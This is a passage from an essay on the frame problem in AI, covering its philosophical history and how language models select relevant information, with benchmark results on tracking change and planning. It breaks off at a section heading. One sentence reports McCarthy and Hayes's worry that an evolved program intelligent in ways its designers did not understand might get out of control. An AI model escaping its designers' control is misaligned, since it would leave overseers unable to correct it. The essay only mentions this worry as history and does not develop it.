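The remaining difficulty is the number of beliefs, the totality of which Fodor called "vastly too large a space to have to search". Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, answer that a large store need not be slow to search. If a program keeps n items in a balanced, ordered tree, it can find any one in about log₂ n comparisons. That is about 30 comparisons for a billion items, and doubling the number of items adds one more. This is why a search engine can find every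 page that contains two given words, among billions of pages, in a fraction of a second.

The reply is right about how much work searching takes, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner knows what to search for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone searching the web for "banana" and "mandolin". The engine finds the pages at once, but only after a person has typed the words. A reasoner in the middle of some other task would first have to work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up. In the football example, you could get to the match in very few lookups by looking up "beer" and finding the belief about your friend's drinking. But "beer" would also bring up beliefs about brewing, prices and hangovers, and an index does not determine which of them to follow.

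### Settling for good enough

If people miss relevant facts all the time, perhaps a robot needs only to do about as well. This reply draws on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that real reasoners have limited time and memory, so they settle for solutions that are good enough. Such a reasoner uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide where to look and when to stop. It will make mistakes, just as a novice chess player who knows all the rules can overlook the consequences of a move.

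Fodor replied that limiting what to consider doesn't help until we know where to set the limit. Chow illustrates the difficulty with the deliberately silly rule of considering only the top three items on your grocery list, whatever the task. The rule is very fast but almost always useless. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, presents the same objection as a dilemma. If the limit is the same in every situation, we have no reason to expect it to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. If it varies with the situation, something has to recognise the situation and choose the limit, which is the original problem again.

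According to Chow, pointing to programs whose heuristics work doesn't answer the objection either, because their programmers had already decided what was relevant to the task. R2D1 would have survived if its programmers had told it to check what else was on the wagon.

Fodor also argued that a reasoner would need a heuristic for choosing heuristics, then another for choosing that one, and so on without end. Chow rightly rejects this argument. A feature of the situation can trigger a heuristic directly, or the heuristic can be built into the system, so the reasoner doesn't need another heuristic to choose it.

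Sperber and Wilson offer the most developed account of where to look for relevant information and when to stop. They define information as more relevant the more it changes what you believe and the less effort it takes to process. Suppose you have a lottery ticket. Learning that you have won $500 is more relevant than learning that you have won either $10, $500 or $1,000, because it tells you more and takes no more effort to process. It is also more relevant than a logically equivalent riddle about square roots, because it is easier to understand.

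The mind cannot calculate this ratio for everything it knows, since that would put it in R2D1's position. Sperber and Wilson propose that it starts with whatever comes to mind most easily, continues while the thinking produces results, and turns to something else when it no longer does. This works only if what comes to mind easily tends to be useful, and they argue that evolution and learning have made it so. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes.

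Chow reaches a similar view by comparing memory to a bookcase. If hundreds of books are arranged by author, you can find *The Hound of the Baskervilles* quickly by looking for Conan Doyle, but no clever search method will do nearly as well if they are in random order. Outside high-stakes reasoning such as science or philosophy, people typically don't try to make sure they have missed nothing relevant, so in Chow's view they don't usually solve the problem in the form that worried Fodor. They get by because their knowledge is well organised, though he admits that we struggle to understand how.

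AI researchers had already tried to supply such organisation by hand. Minsky's "frames" and Roger Schank's "scripts" describe stereotyped situations, and a program that recognises such a situation can look up what to expect and what to check. Dennett thought this approach solved the frame problem in advance for the cases its designers foresaw. When something unusual happened, the programs behaved like insects trapped in a fixed routine, and a designer had to patch them. Dennett thought a better system would have to learn from its own errors.

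### Sleeping dogs and fridgeons

Most programs in classical AI update their beliefs by what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the facts that an action is known to affect and leave the rest as they were. STRIPS, the planner described earlier, works this way. The strategy saves a great deal of time, but it misses indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup that holds it.

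Fodor objected that the strategy is sensible only if most facts stay the same when something happens, and that whether they do depends on which descriptions of the world we count as facts. He invented the "fridgeon" to show this. A particle is a fridgeon whenever Fodor's fridge is running, so when he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon and an astronomical number of facts change.

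This causes no trouble in logic, since a single formula covers all the changes:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)

An object x is a fridgeon in situation s if and only if x is a particle and the fridge is on in s. Leaving such predicates out is hard to justify. We assume that things mostly stay the same because we have seen them do so, but we have seen this only for properties like colour and position. Someone who tracked properties like being a fridgeon would have seen constant change.

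The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised a similar puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two predicates lead to different predictions about emeralds after that date. We cannot determine from the observations alone which predicate to use.

Sperber and Wilson answer that inferring that a particle is a fridgeon isn't worth the effort, because nothing else follows from it. If you infer that some food is refrigerated, you can also infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and more follows from that. They concede that people also have elaborate but useless systems of concepts, such as astrology. They say most concepts are more useful than these because cognition evolved to give organisms some control over their surroundings, and roughly true theories do this best.

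This suggests that a learner could discover good predicates by finding out which ones help it predict and act, though it doesn't supply the principle Fodor asked for, which would choose predicates in advance. A classical program can't discover predicates this way if its designer chose them all beforehand.

### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Relevance also depends on the task. If the robot takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that it can now wipe the shelf where the cup stood. A designer might therefore list the relevant facts for each context and have the program first identify which context it is in.

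The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that this leads to an infinite regress. To recognise two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out features such as shape and hair from the shadows and highlights, and it can tell that they are relevant only in a broader context, such as a domestic scene. But it must also recognise the scene by its relevant features, and so "the AI worker is faced with a regress of contexts".

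Phone cameras now detect faces without first identifying the setting, which undercuts the example. A regress of this kind stops once some features trigger a response without further interpretation, and Dreyfus did not show that this is impossible. His point about how far such successes generalize is stronger. Classical programs had worked in settings such as chess, where designers could list every relevant fact beforehand, while people cope with situations for which nobody has made such a list.

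Dreyfus's own proposal drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people are always in some situation that matters to them, a condition he called "thrownness". On this view, it is a mistake to suppose that people begin with meaningless data and then work out what it means. Heidegger observed that we hear a motorcycle or a creaking wagon straight away, and that it takes an artificial frame of mind to hear a pure noise.

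Dreyfus added that skill is a readiness to deal with what normally turns up, not a stored set of facts. A city looks different to someone who has learned their way around it, and they feel drawn to the right turning without consulting a list of relevant streets. An agent like this never has to work out which of its beliefs are relevant, so the frame problem does not arise.

Wheeler accepts much of this but thinks it is badly incomplete, because it describes what skilled action is like without explaining how a physical system could produce it. His main example of a mechanism is a robot that Barbara Webb built to model how a female cricket finds a mate. The eardrum nearer to a singing male vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns towards that side. Two nerve cells, one connected to each ear, pass the signal to the legs. Their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's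 song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm does not steer her. The cricket never has to decide which sounds are relevant, because her nervous system responds only to the male's song.

As Wheeler recognises, this works within a single context. Evolution has settled what matters to a cricket looking for a mate, much as a programmer settles what matters in chess. Wheeler therefore separates the problem of acting well within a context from that of moving between an open-ended number of contexts. A collection of special-purpose mechanisms doesn't solve the second problem. Dreyfus similarly complained that Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

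Wheeler's proposal for moving between contexts relies on systems whose parts constantly change one another's behaviour, so that the whole network can reorganise itself. His examples are GasNets, small artificial networks in which simulated gases spread and alter how nearby units respond. Researchers had used them to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler called the evidence "far from decisive". Research on such networks has not made the evidence much stronger since. The general-purpose controllers at the top of Playground's November 2026 ranking are language models.

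Dreyfus and Wheeler also disagreed about internal representations. Dreyfus thought they were a source of the frame problem and should have no basic role. Wheeler replied with the example of a robot that steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. It builds a temporary map of the directions to avoid, uses it for its next movement, and then makes a new one. The map is a representation, but it contains only what that movement needs, so the robot has no store of neutral facts to sort through. The example shows that representations don't have to create the relevance problem, at least in a robot with one job.

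### Many processes at once

Shanahan and Baars tried to keep the flexibility that worried Fodor while avoiding the endless list of implications that Dennett's robot R2D1 works through. They considered the robot absurd because it examines implications one at a time. Their alternative is the global workspace, which Baars had proposed as a theory of consciousness. Many specialised processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the other processes, which respond to it, and the competition starts again.

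In the wagon story, one process might plan the route to the door while another keeps track of what is resting on what. When the plan to pull the wagon reaches the workspace, the second process can supply the fact that the bomb is on it. No central process has to search everything the robot knows, and information from any specialist process can still affect the plan. Shanahan and Baars suggest that the brain may solve the frame problem this way, and tentatively that consciousness may accompany the solution.

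The proposal explains how a system could consider a great deal in a short time, but it is less clear why the right process should win the competition. The process that tracks the bomb needs a stronger signal than one that registers the colour of the walls, and something has to set the strength of those signals. Parallel processing doesn't do that by itself. Dennett had attributed most of the optimism about parallel computers to handwaving, and McCarthy agreed that such machines would not generate new ideas on their own.

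### Whether neural networks face the problem

If experience organises knowledge so that relevant facts come to mind, neural networks are an obvious candidate for solving the frame problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers who used them to model the mind called their approach connectionism. Such a network stores what it has learned across its weights, which act together on each new input, so it has no list of sentences to search. Horgan and Tienson (1994) suggested that understanding a brain or network as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time according to mathematical laws, could lead to a non-classical solution to frame-type problems.

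Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, examined the claim that connectionism could easily handle the frame problem while classical cognitive science could not solve it. They concluded that the problem was no less serious for connectionism. A network represents things by patterns of activity across many units, and they questioned whether such patterns could encode and process large amounts of information with complex structure. A network has to distinguish a spoon in a cup on a table from a cup on a spoon on a table, which takes more than associating spoons, cups and tables. It has to do the same for everything else it knows, and models that handled small examples might not scale up.

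The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites the philosopher Richard Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem arises for networks. This view supports Samuels's defense of classical computation against Fodor, because if every account of the mind has to explain how people find what is relevant, the difficulty of doing so is no reason to reject the classical account in particular. As Shanahan and Baars put it, the problem is equally an issue for connectionists once they accept that thought has systematic structure, so that anyone who can think that the cup is on the saucer can also think that the saucer is on the cup.

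The doubt about scale was reasonable in 1998, but it no longer holds in that form. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can carry out days of engineering work, and a model that can do this has to process a great deal of complexly structured information. However, a network that has learned more also has more irrelevant knowledge to exclude in any given task. Having all its knowledge available at once does not ensure that it uses the relevant part, so training has to bring this about. In a language model, much of this selection is done by attention, which the networks in this dispute lacked.

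## How a language model selects what is relevant

The 1969 paper that introduced the frame problem also rejected the idea that a machine could become intelligent by learning to predict sequences. Some researchers at the time thought that intelligence was the ability to predict the rest of a sequence from its past. McCarthy and Hayes called this approach "metaphysically adequate but epistemologically inadequate". It is metaphysically adequate because we could, in principle, treat everything a person experiences as one long sequence of events. It is epistemologically inadequate because a raw sequence is an unworkable format for the facts people have. Someone who correctly predicts the course of a football match predicts that one team is getting tired and will start to make mistakes, not the play of light and shadow or the exact movements of the crowd. A machine that received only the raw sequence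 would first have to find an encoding in terms such as "team" and "tired". McCarthy and Hayes thought this was harder than anything the designers of sequence predictors were prepared to attempt.

Language models are sequence predictors, but their sequences are largely text, and the people who wrote it had already done much of the encoding. A sports reporter, for example, writes in a match report that the team was tired. McCarthy and Hayes considered ordinary language adequate for the facts that people tell each other, though not for what people know about recognising a face. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to a robot that learns from camera images than to a text-only model. Even with text, a language model has to select the earlier words that matter for predicting the next one, and it does this mainly through attention.

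### How attention weighs the prompt

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. According to *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024), this design is at the heart of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In each layer, the network multiplies every token's vector by three tables of trained numbers, which gives three new vectors. The token's query serves to find useful tokens, its key serves to let other tokens find it, and its value holds the information it passes on. The formula is:

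Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. QKᵀ compares each query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives one number for each pair of tokens. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger numbers, so the network divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Softmax, which also turns next-token scores into probabilities, then turns the results into weights that add up to one for each query. Multiplying by V mixes the values in proportion to these weights.

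Suppose a robot's prompt contains the facts that a bomb is on the wagon, the wagon has four wheels and the walls are blue. The prompt ends with the question of what will happen if the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. To keep the numbers small, we treat each fact as a single token with a four-entry key, and let the question's query be (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Fact | Key | Query times key | Score (divided by √4) | e to that power | Weight |
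|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb is on the wagon | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 |
| The wagon has four wheels | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| The walls are blue | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

The question's vector now contains mostly information about the bomb, though no programmer wrote a rule that bombs matter more than walls. Training adjusted the three tables until they gave useful scores, and scores that favor the bomb are useful because information about it helps the model predict the text that follows such a passage.

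A real model runs many of these operations in parallel in every layer, each with its own tables. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can connect "it" with "class". They say that the weights reflect "contextual relevance", which is a fair description if relevance means usefulness for the model's output. Each weight also depends on the other scores. If the bomb's score stays at 4 and a thousand other facts each score 0, the bomb's weight falls from 0.94 to about 0.05. With a score of 10, its weight would still be about 0.96. The model can therefore still give the relevant fact most of the weight in a long prompt, but it has to score that fact above the rest by a wider margin.

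### Two stores of knowledge

A language model draws on its prompt and its trained weights in very different ways. In the prompt, standard attention compares each token with every token before it. Each attention operation needs about half a million comparisons for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and about five billion for one of 100,000. Each comparison is only a short multiplication, and chips can do huge numbers of them at once. Some designs save time by skipping some of the comparisons, but they need a way to choose which ones to skip.

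The weights hold what the model learned in training about friction, bombs and turkey sandwiches, but not as separate items, so the model doesn't search them one by one. Every token goes through the same kind of multiplications, whatever it is about. When the model processes the word "bomb", these multiplications change the word's vector in ways that make a later mention of an explosion more likely. What the model has learned about Mount Everest is spread over the same weights but has little effect on the result. The amount of computation depends on the size of the network, not on how many facts it has learned.

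The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of how sentence-like representations could capture relevance at all from the computational question of how reasoning could stay within what is relevant without taking impossibly long. Language models largely remove the computational problem. Fodor's argument against computation relied on the idea that a program would have to examine far too many beliefs. A language model can examine everything in its prompt, and it can use its trained knowledge without examining it piece by piece. It also does not have to judge each sentence in isolation, because after the first layers a token's vector already carries information from the tokens before it.

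A fast selection can still be a bad one. With different numbers in its tables, the model would do the same calculation in the same time but give the blue walls a weight of 0.94. The formula therefore explains only how the model can select quickly. To explain why it selects well, we have to look at how training changed those numbers.

### When the material does not fit in the prompt

Every model has a maximum prompt length, and a company's records or a robot's experience over a year can easily exceed it, so a person or program has to select what to include. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* presents the frame problem to models as a written prompt. Tests like this don't cover that selection, because the tester has already assembled the material.

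A common method is retrieval. A program cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector. It does the same with each question, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and copies perhaps the best ten into the prompt. Similarity is a useful but imperfect cue to relevance. In Chow's example of the beer in your friend's fridge, the program would find passages about beer and fridges but probably miss the result of tonight's match. Attention can't correct this omission, since it can only weigh what is in the prompt.

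The model can do better if it runs the search itself. In a tool call, it writes a request, such as a search query or the name of a file to open, and another program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The model might first look up the friend's habits, read about the drinking after wins, and then search for the match result. This is closer to how people find things out. *Realize What Matters* (2026) bases a method for organising large amounts of material on a similar idea from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. In his theory, people cope with far more information than they can hold in mind by finding a good way to represent the problem, and what is relevant becomes clear only as they interact with their surroundings. However, the model must still detect that information is missing before it can request it.

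Selecting what is relevant is harder still with memory files and summaries, because an agent must choose which facts to keep before it has the task that will require them. It may write notes for later sessions, or replace the older part of a nearly full prompt with a summary. Suppose a kitchen robot summarises its morning as "washed the dishes and put them away" and omits that it left a teaspoon in a cup. When it carries the cup to the table that afternoon, attention cannot retrieve the omitted fact, because it is no longer in the prompt. Keeping the full record and searching it when necessary avoids this loss, but the robot will find the entry about the teaspoon only if something prompts it to search for one.

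### Reasoning step by step

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each token they write joins the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it. A network's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can take to produce one token, but a hundred tokens of reasoning give it a hundred passes through those layers. Writing also brings knowledge from the weights into the prompt. For example, the prompt may not mention that things on a wagon move with it, but once the model has written "the bomb will come along", every later step can use that sentence directly.

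The same ability could make a model fail like Dennett's third robot, R2D1, which kept listing irrelevant implications until the bomb exploded. A model could keep writing that the colour of the walls doesn't matter, that the number of wheels doesn't matter, and so on until it ran out of time. Each of these sentences would also join the prompt and draw attention away from the useful ones. But a model has an advantage over R2D1 because it can leave out an implication without first deriving it. If training has gone well, a sentence about the walls has a low probability at that point, so the model doesn't write it.

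A language model also needs a way to determine when to stop reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Fodor compared the frame problem to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The model stops when it produces a marker that ends its reasoning or reaches a limit its developers set. Training on tasks with checkable answers can teach it roughly how much reasoning such tasks need. A limit ensures that the model eventually acts, but not that it has considered everything relevant by then.

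### Having no list of beliefs

One response is that the relevance problem does not arise for language models. Philosophers posed it for robots that store explicit sentences, and a system without such a store has no sentences to check after each action. Dreyfus is the natural defender of this view, although his argument was about brains. He favoured the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's account, in which past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of attractors, or states that its activity tends to settle into. A new situation moves the activity towards one of these states, and the animal responds without consulting stored facts. Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, report that Dreyfus was also enthusiastic about artificial neural networks for a time.

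The argument is right that the weights contain no list of facts, but what a model knows can still go out of date because the weights normally don't change after training. If a country gets a new prime minister the day after training ends, the model has no entry to delete, and its answers about who appoints the cabinet and who lives in the official residence should also change.

An agent that keeps notes also has a list of facts to keep up to date. If its memory file records that a cup and the spoon in it are in the cupboard, both entries become false when the agent takes the cup out. The agent can rewrite them, as a STRIPS planner had to, or it can add a line recording the move. In the second case, it relies on attention to favour the new line over the old ones and on its trained knowledge to work out where the spoon is. Either way, it has to update the facts correctly. The claim that the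 frame problem dissolves therefore applies much better to a model that answers a single question than to one that works for days.

### Relevance borrowed from writers

A second view is that language models move the problem into their training data and into whatever assembles the prompt. Durt and colleagues give the best account of the role of training data. They grant that in many situations models "seem to know which facts are relevant", which Dreyfus had considered the real difficulty, but they don't think this requires understanding. People write from experience, so what they choose to mention, and in what order, leaves patterns in the text. A recipe, for example, mentions salt but leaves out unrelated facts such as the height of Mount Everest. A model that has learned these patterns can reproduce the choices, along with their clichés and biases. Readers also help by filling in context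 that the text leaves out.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) treats a language model's dependence on past text as a modern form of the frame problem, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that language keeps changing, while a model is limited to its training data and cannot learn incrementally as people do. This is too strong if it means that a model can't use anything new. A prompt can define a newly coined word, and the model can use it for the rest of the conversation. But the weights don't change, so the prompt has to define the word again in the next conversation, as the paper's view would lead us to expect.

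This seems correct about where the models' ability comes from, but it is a less convincing reason to say that they haven't solved the problem. People don't start from nothing either when they work out what is relevant. According to Sperber and Wilson, evolution and learning arranged human memory so that useful things come to mind easily. Also, people no longer write every prompt. A model that coordinates hundreds of subordinate agents, as Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 does, has to decide what to tell each of them, and if it decides well, nobody else has solved the problem for it.

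A language model's dependence on writers is a more serious weakness where they have written little. People seldom mention what every reader already knows, and nobody has yet written about a situation that has never come up. In such cases the model has to generalise from what people did write, and we can only find out whether it does so correctly by testing it.

### Success without an explanation

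McCarthy and Hayes anticipated a third possibility, that a machine could handle relevance without anyone understanding how. They said researchers could avoid the philosophical problems by simulating natural selection, mutating programs in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved. They thought this might succeed but called it "a dangerous procedure", because a program that was intelligent in a way its designer didn't understand might get out of control. Developers train language models by adjusting numerical weights, not by random mutation, but the result is similar in that a model selects what is relevant using billions of weights that no person chose.

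Researchers can put such a system to use before they understand it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a model of human reasoning in which a language model supplies the relevant considerations. Ideally, a reasoner would work out the probability of an answer A to a problem τ in the light of K, everything it knows. Since this would take far too long, they propose that people use only a small relevant part, K′:

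P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K)

The language model proposes which factors matter and how they depend on each other, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster. It produces several proposals, scores them, and uses the best one to write a small program that represents these dependencies as probabilities. A standard inference procedure then calculates the answer from the program.

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people who read short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, then judged the athletes and predicted the results. In the hardest of the three experiments, the stories included remarks that other participants had made up to change people's predictions, so the researchers could not fix the relevant factors in advance. The system matched human judgments better than the same language model did alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence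 that people may separate finding what matters from reasoning about it. It doesn't show that today's language models reason badly alone, since the study tested an earlier model and measured how closely its answers matched people's. And because a language model finds what is relevant, the theory explains relevance only as far as we understand language models.

Researchers are learning more about how language models select what is relevant, at least in narrow cases. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to use "keys" and ignore the nearer word "cabinet". Millière and Buckner describe a study in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which made its verb agreement worse. Other researchers identified the parts of a network that carry out the agreement. These findings explain how a model picks out one relevant word. Explaining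 how a model finds the considerations that matter over days of engineering work is a far larger task. For now, where language models do succeed in selecting what is relevant, their success seems mostly unexplained.

### Whether relevance needs a living agent

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that no algorithm can solve the relevance problem, however well it performs. One of its co-authors is Vervaeke, whose theory *Realize What Matters* turns into a computational method. The same surroundings matter differently to different organisms. Water is like thick syrup to a microscopic paramecium, which has to drill through it, while a porpoise feels almost none of this thickness and needs a streamlined shape. What is relevant also depends on goals. A bacterium has goals of its own because it has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so nutrients are good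 for it and toxins are bad. An algorithm gets its goals from outside and has nothing to lose. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that algorithms don't fail at the problem of relevance, because they "never even encounter it".

They also give a regress argument, much like Fodor's about choosing heuristics. A program that searches for the relevant features of a situation needs another search to set the limits of the first, and so on. Listing the relevant features beforehand does not avoid this, because the world has no fixed stock of them and they share no common property. Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument to machine learning without labelled examples, where they say the programmer still provides the frame, but less directly. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Jaeger (2024) concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

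The regress argument proves too much, because it would also apply to organisms if they had to choose every limit by a further search. Jaeger and colleagues explain that organisms avoid the regress because evolution has preserved responses that worked for earlier generations, so a bacterium can treat a toxin as bad without deciding to. Training also leaves a system with responses that worked before. Evolution and training may differ in other important ways, but the regress argument doesn't show that they do. A frame can also be fixed without being narrow. A model's vocabulary of tokens is fixed, but so is the alphabet, and people can use the alphabet to write about things that nobody had thought of when it was invented.

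Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They ask why we should expect to formalise the world if even mathematics can't be completely formalised. The comparison is suggestive but isn't a proof. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that results of this kind concern mathematical models, and that nobody has proved that nature itself contains undecidable processes. They still think that cognition may turn out to exceed computation.

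A blog review of the paper, also titled *Naturalizing relevance realization*, objects that Jaeger and colleagues define computation too narrowly, as what a conventional computer does. It suggests that life is "hypercomputational", computing in ways no conventional computer can. Even if this is right, language models can't compute in those ways, because they run on conventional computers.

Jaeger and colleagues concede that an algorithm can mimic the selection of what is relevant, but say it can never capture it completely. They also say that algorithms cannot identify or solve problems that their rules don't contain, explicitly or implicitly. Claude Fable 5.2's work on loosely specified engineering projects counts against this claim if "implicitly" is read narrowly. If the word covers anything a model could generalise from trillions of tokens, it is hard to see what result would count against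 the claim.

Jaeger and colleagues' strongest point is that nothing is relevant *to* a language model, since nothing is good or bad for it. This may well be true of current models. But what is relevant to a task often doesn't depend on the needs of whoever does it. An accountant can find the receipts that matter for a client's tax return with no stake in the refund. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the accountant learned to care about such things as a living being with needs. That would explain how people acquire this ability, but it wouldn't show that a system without needs must overlook the receipts, or the bomb on the wagon.

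## Tests of language models on change, side effects and irrelevant facts

Researchers now give language models written problems similar to the one that defeated Dennett's first robot. In some, the model has to work out what is true after a series of actions. Others include an irrelevant fact or leave out a relevant one. Since 2024 the leading models have become much better at problems that state every fact they need, but they still fail surprisingly often when they have to supply an important fact themselves.

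### Keeping track of what changes

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, generated questions from 13 small artificial worlds with formal rules, so that a program could work out the correct answers. In their "progression" task, a model reads about a situation and an action and decides what is true afterwards. The answer follows the same rule as the STRIPS planner:

t = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

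Here s is the set of facts that hold before action a, and t is the set that holds afterwards. To get t from s, we remove the facts that the action makes false, del(a), and add the ones it makes true, add(a). We keep all the other facts in s.

One of the worlds has a ferry. Suppose the ferry is at location 0 with car 1 on board, car 0 is parked at location 0, and the ferry sails to location 1. There are four kinds of fact to ask about:

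- "Car 1 is on the ferry" was true and still is.
- "The ferry is at location 0" was true and no longer is.
- "The ferry is at location 1" has become true.
- "Car 0 is on the ferry" was false and still is.

The questions draw on all four kinds, so a model that considered only the effects of the action would have to guess about half the time. The best models of 2024 already did well. GPT-4o correctly answered 94.6% of the true/false questions and 90.0% of the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 97.7% and 96.2%.

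Longer sequences of actions were harder for models in *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), which tested them on the situation after 1, 10 or 19 actions. A typical question asks for every property of a particular ball after a robot has picked things up and put them down. On questions of this type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.5% after one action to 82.0% after ten and 67.4% after 19.

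GPT-4o and two Llama models tracked the direct effects of actions about equally well in short and long sequences, but in longer ones they got worse at tracking facts that no action could change, such as which locations are connected. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models missed these facts because none of the actions mentioned them. A STRIPS planner can't lose such facts because it keeps every fact that an action doesn't delete.

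In Wu and Liu's *ProRAC* (2025), language models kept such a list by applying one action at a time and writing out the complete new situation before going on to the next. On a transport puzzle from Handa and colleagues' benchmark, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the effects of actions from 45.5% to 91.3%. The method helped GPT-4o on most tasks, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in keeping track of the situation, and less of it in not knowing what the actions do. However, on a puzzle about visiting connected locations, GPT-4o's accuracy in describing the whole situation fell from 80% to 53%.

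Handa and colleagues also tested indirect effects. They added rules, for example that a block is clear if nothing is on it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can then make the lower block both clear and stable, although neither property is in the description of lifting. When the models had to list the resulting properties, GPT-4o never gave a fully correct answer and o1-preview did so 18.4% of the time. The published averages and standard errors imply that this was 7 of 38 answers.

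The zero understates GPT-4o's performance, because a single omission makes a whole list count as wrong. On true/false questions about indirect effects, it scored 81% after one action but 57% after 10 or 19, which is close to guessing. It often left out the new properties, even though the prompt defined them. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was relying on memorized standard versions of these puzzles, which don't include those properties.

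Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, investigated whether failures like these come from one weakness or several. They gave a harder version of ACPBench, in which models write their own answers, to open models with up to 27 billion weights. A formula with two separate abilities gave the best account of which questions each model got right:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

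The model's two abilities are θ₁ and θ₂, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each. The function σ turns each ability minus its difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, the model has an 18% chance of answering correctly.

Larger models and longer reasoning did better at identifying what an action requires and what it changes, which is the ability the logical frame problem concerns. They did hardly any better at judging whether a situation can ever come about or what every route to a goal must pass through. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so this second ability may improve as models grow further.

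### Planning with disguised names

A planner must track change over a whole plan, because each step depends on what earlier steps did. *PlanBench* (2022) tests this with toy blocks, and a second version disguises all the names. In the original version, a robot hand can pick up a block that is on the table with nothing on top of it. In the disguised version, picking up a block is called "attack". The planner can attack an object only if it has the properties "province" and "planet", among other conditions, and the attack replaces those properties with "pain".

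A STRIPS planner treats the two versions as the same problem because names make no difference to it. A language model that relies on what people have written about blocks loses that help in the disguised version. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems but only 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the names were random. Earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems.

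In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder problems than PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks instead of at most five. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight worlds, gave the models no tools, and verified every plan with a program. The table shows how many tasks some of the systems solved. Scorpion Maidu is a classical planner that won part of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

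| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight worlds in its written reasoning despite their random names, so memory may have helped it there. In the other four, it solved only 7 fewer tasks than the 141 it had solved with the original names. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and losing track of one important fact can ruin such a plan. These results are strong evidence that language models can keep track of what actions change and what they leave alone. However, the models use more computation than classical planners, which typically need only seconds on one processor core.

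Results still vary a good deal between models. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini-3-flash solved 97.0% of the disguised block problems by itself, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. Across four PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% and the smaller GPT-5-mini 77%, so GPT-5.4's low score may reflect its setup more than its ability. When GPT-5.4 translated the disguised problems into a formal language for a classical planner to solve, the success rate was 100%. GPT-5-mini graded these answers, which is less reliable than using a checking program.

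The prompts in all these planning tests list every kind of action with its preconditions and effects. Whoever wrote them had already decided what was relevant, as the designers of classical programs did. A model that succeeds can work out consequences within such a list, but it might not be able to draw up the list itself or notice an indirect effect that the list leaves out.

### Ignoring an irrelevant sentence

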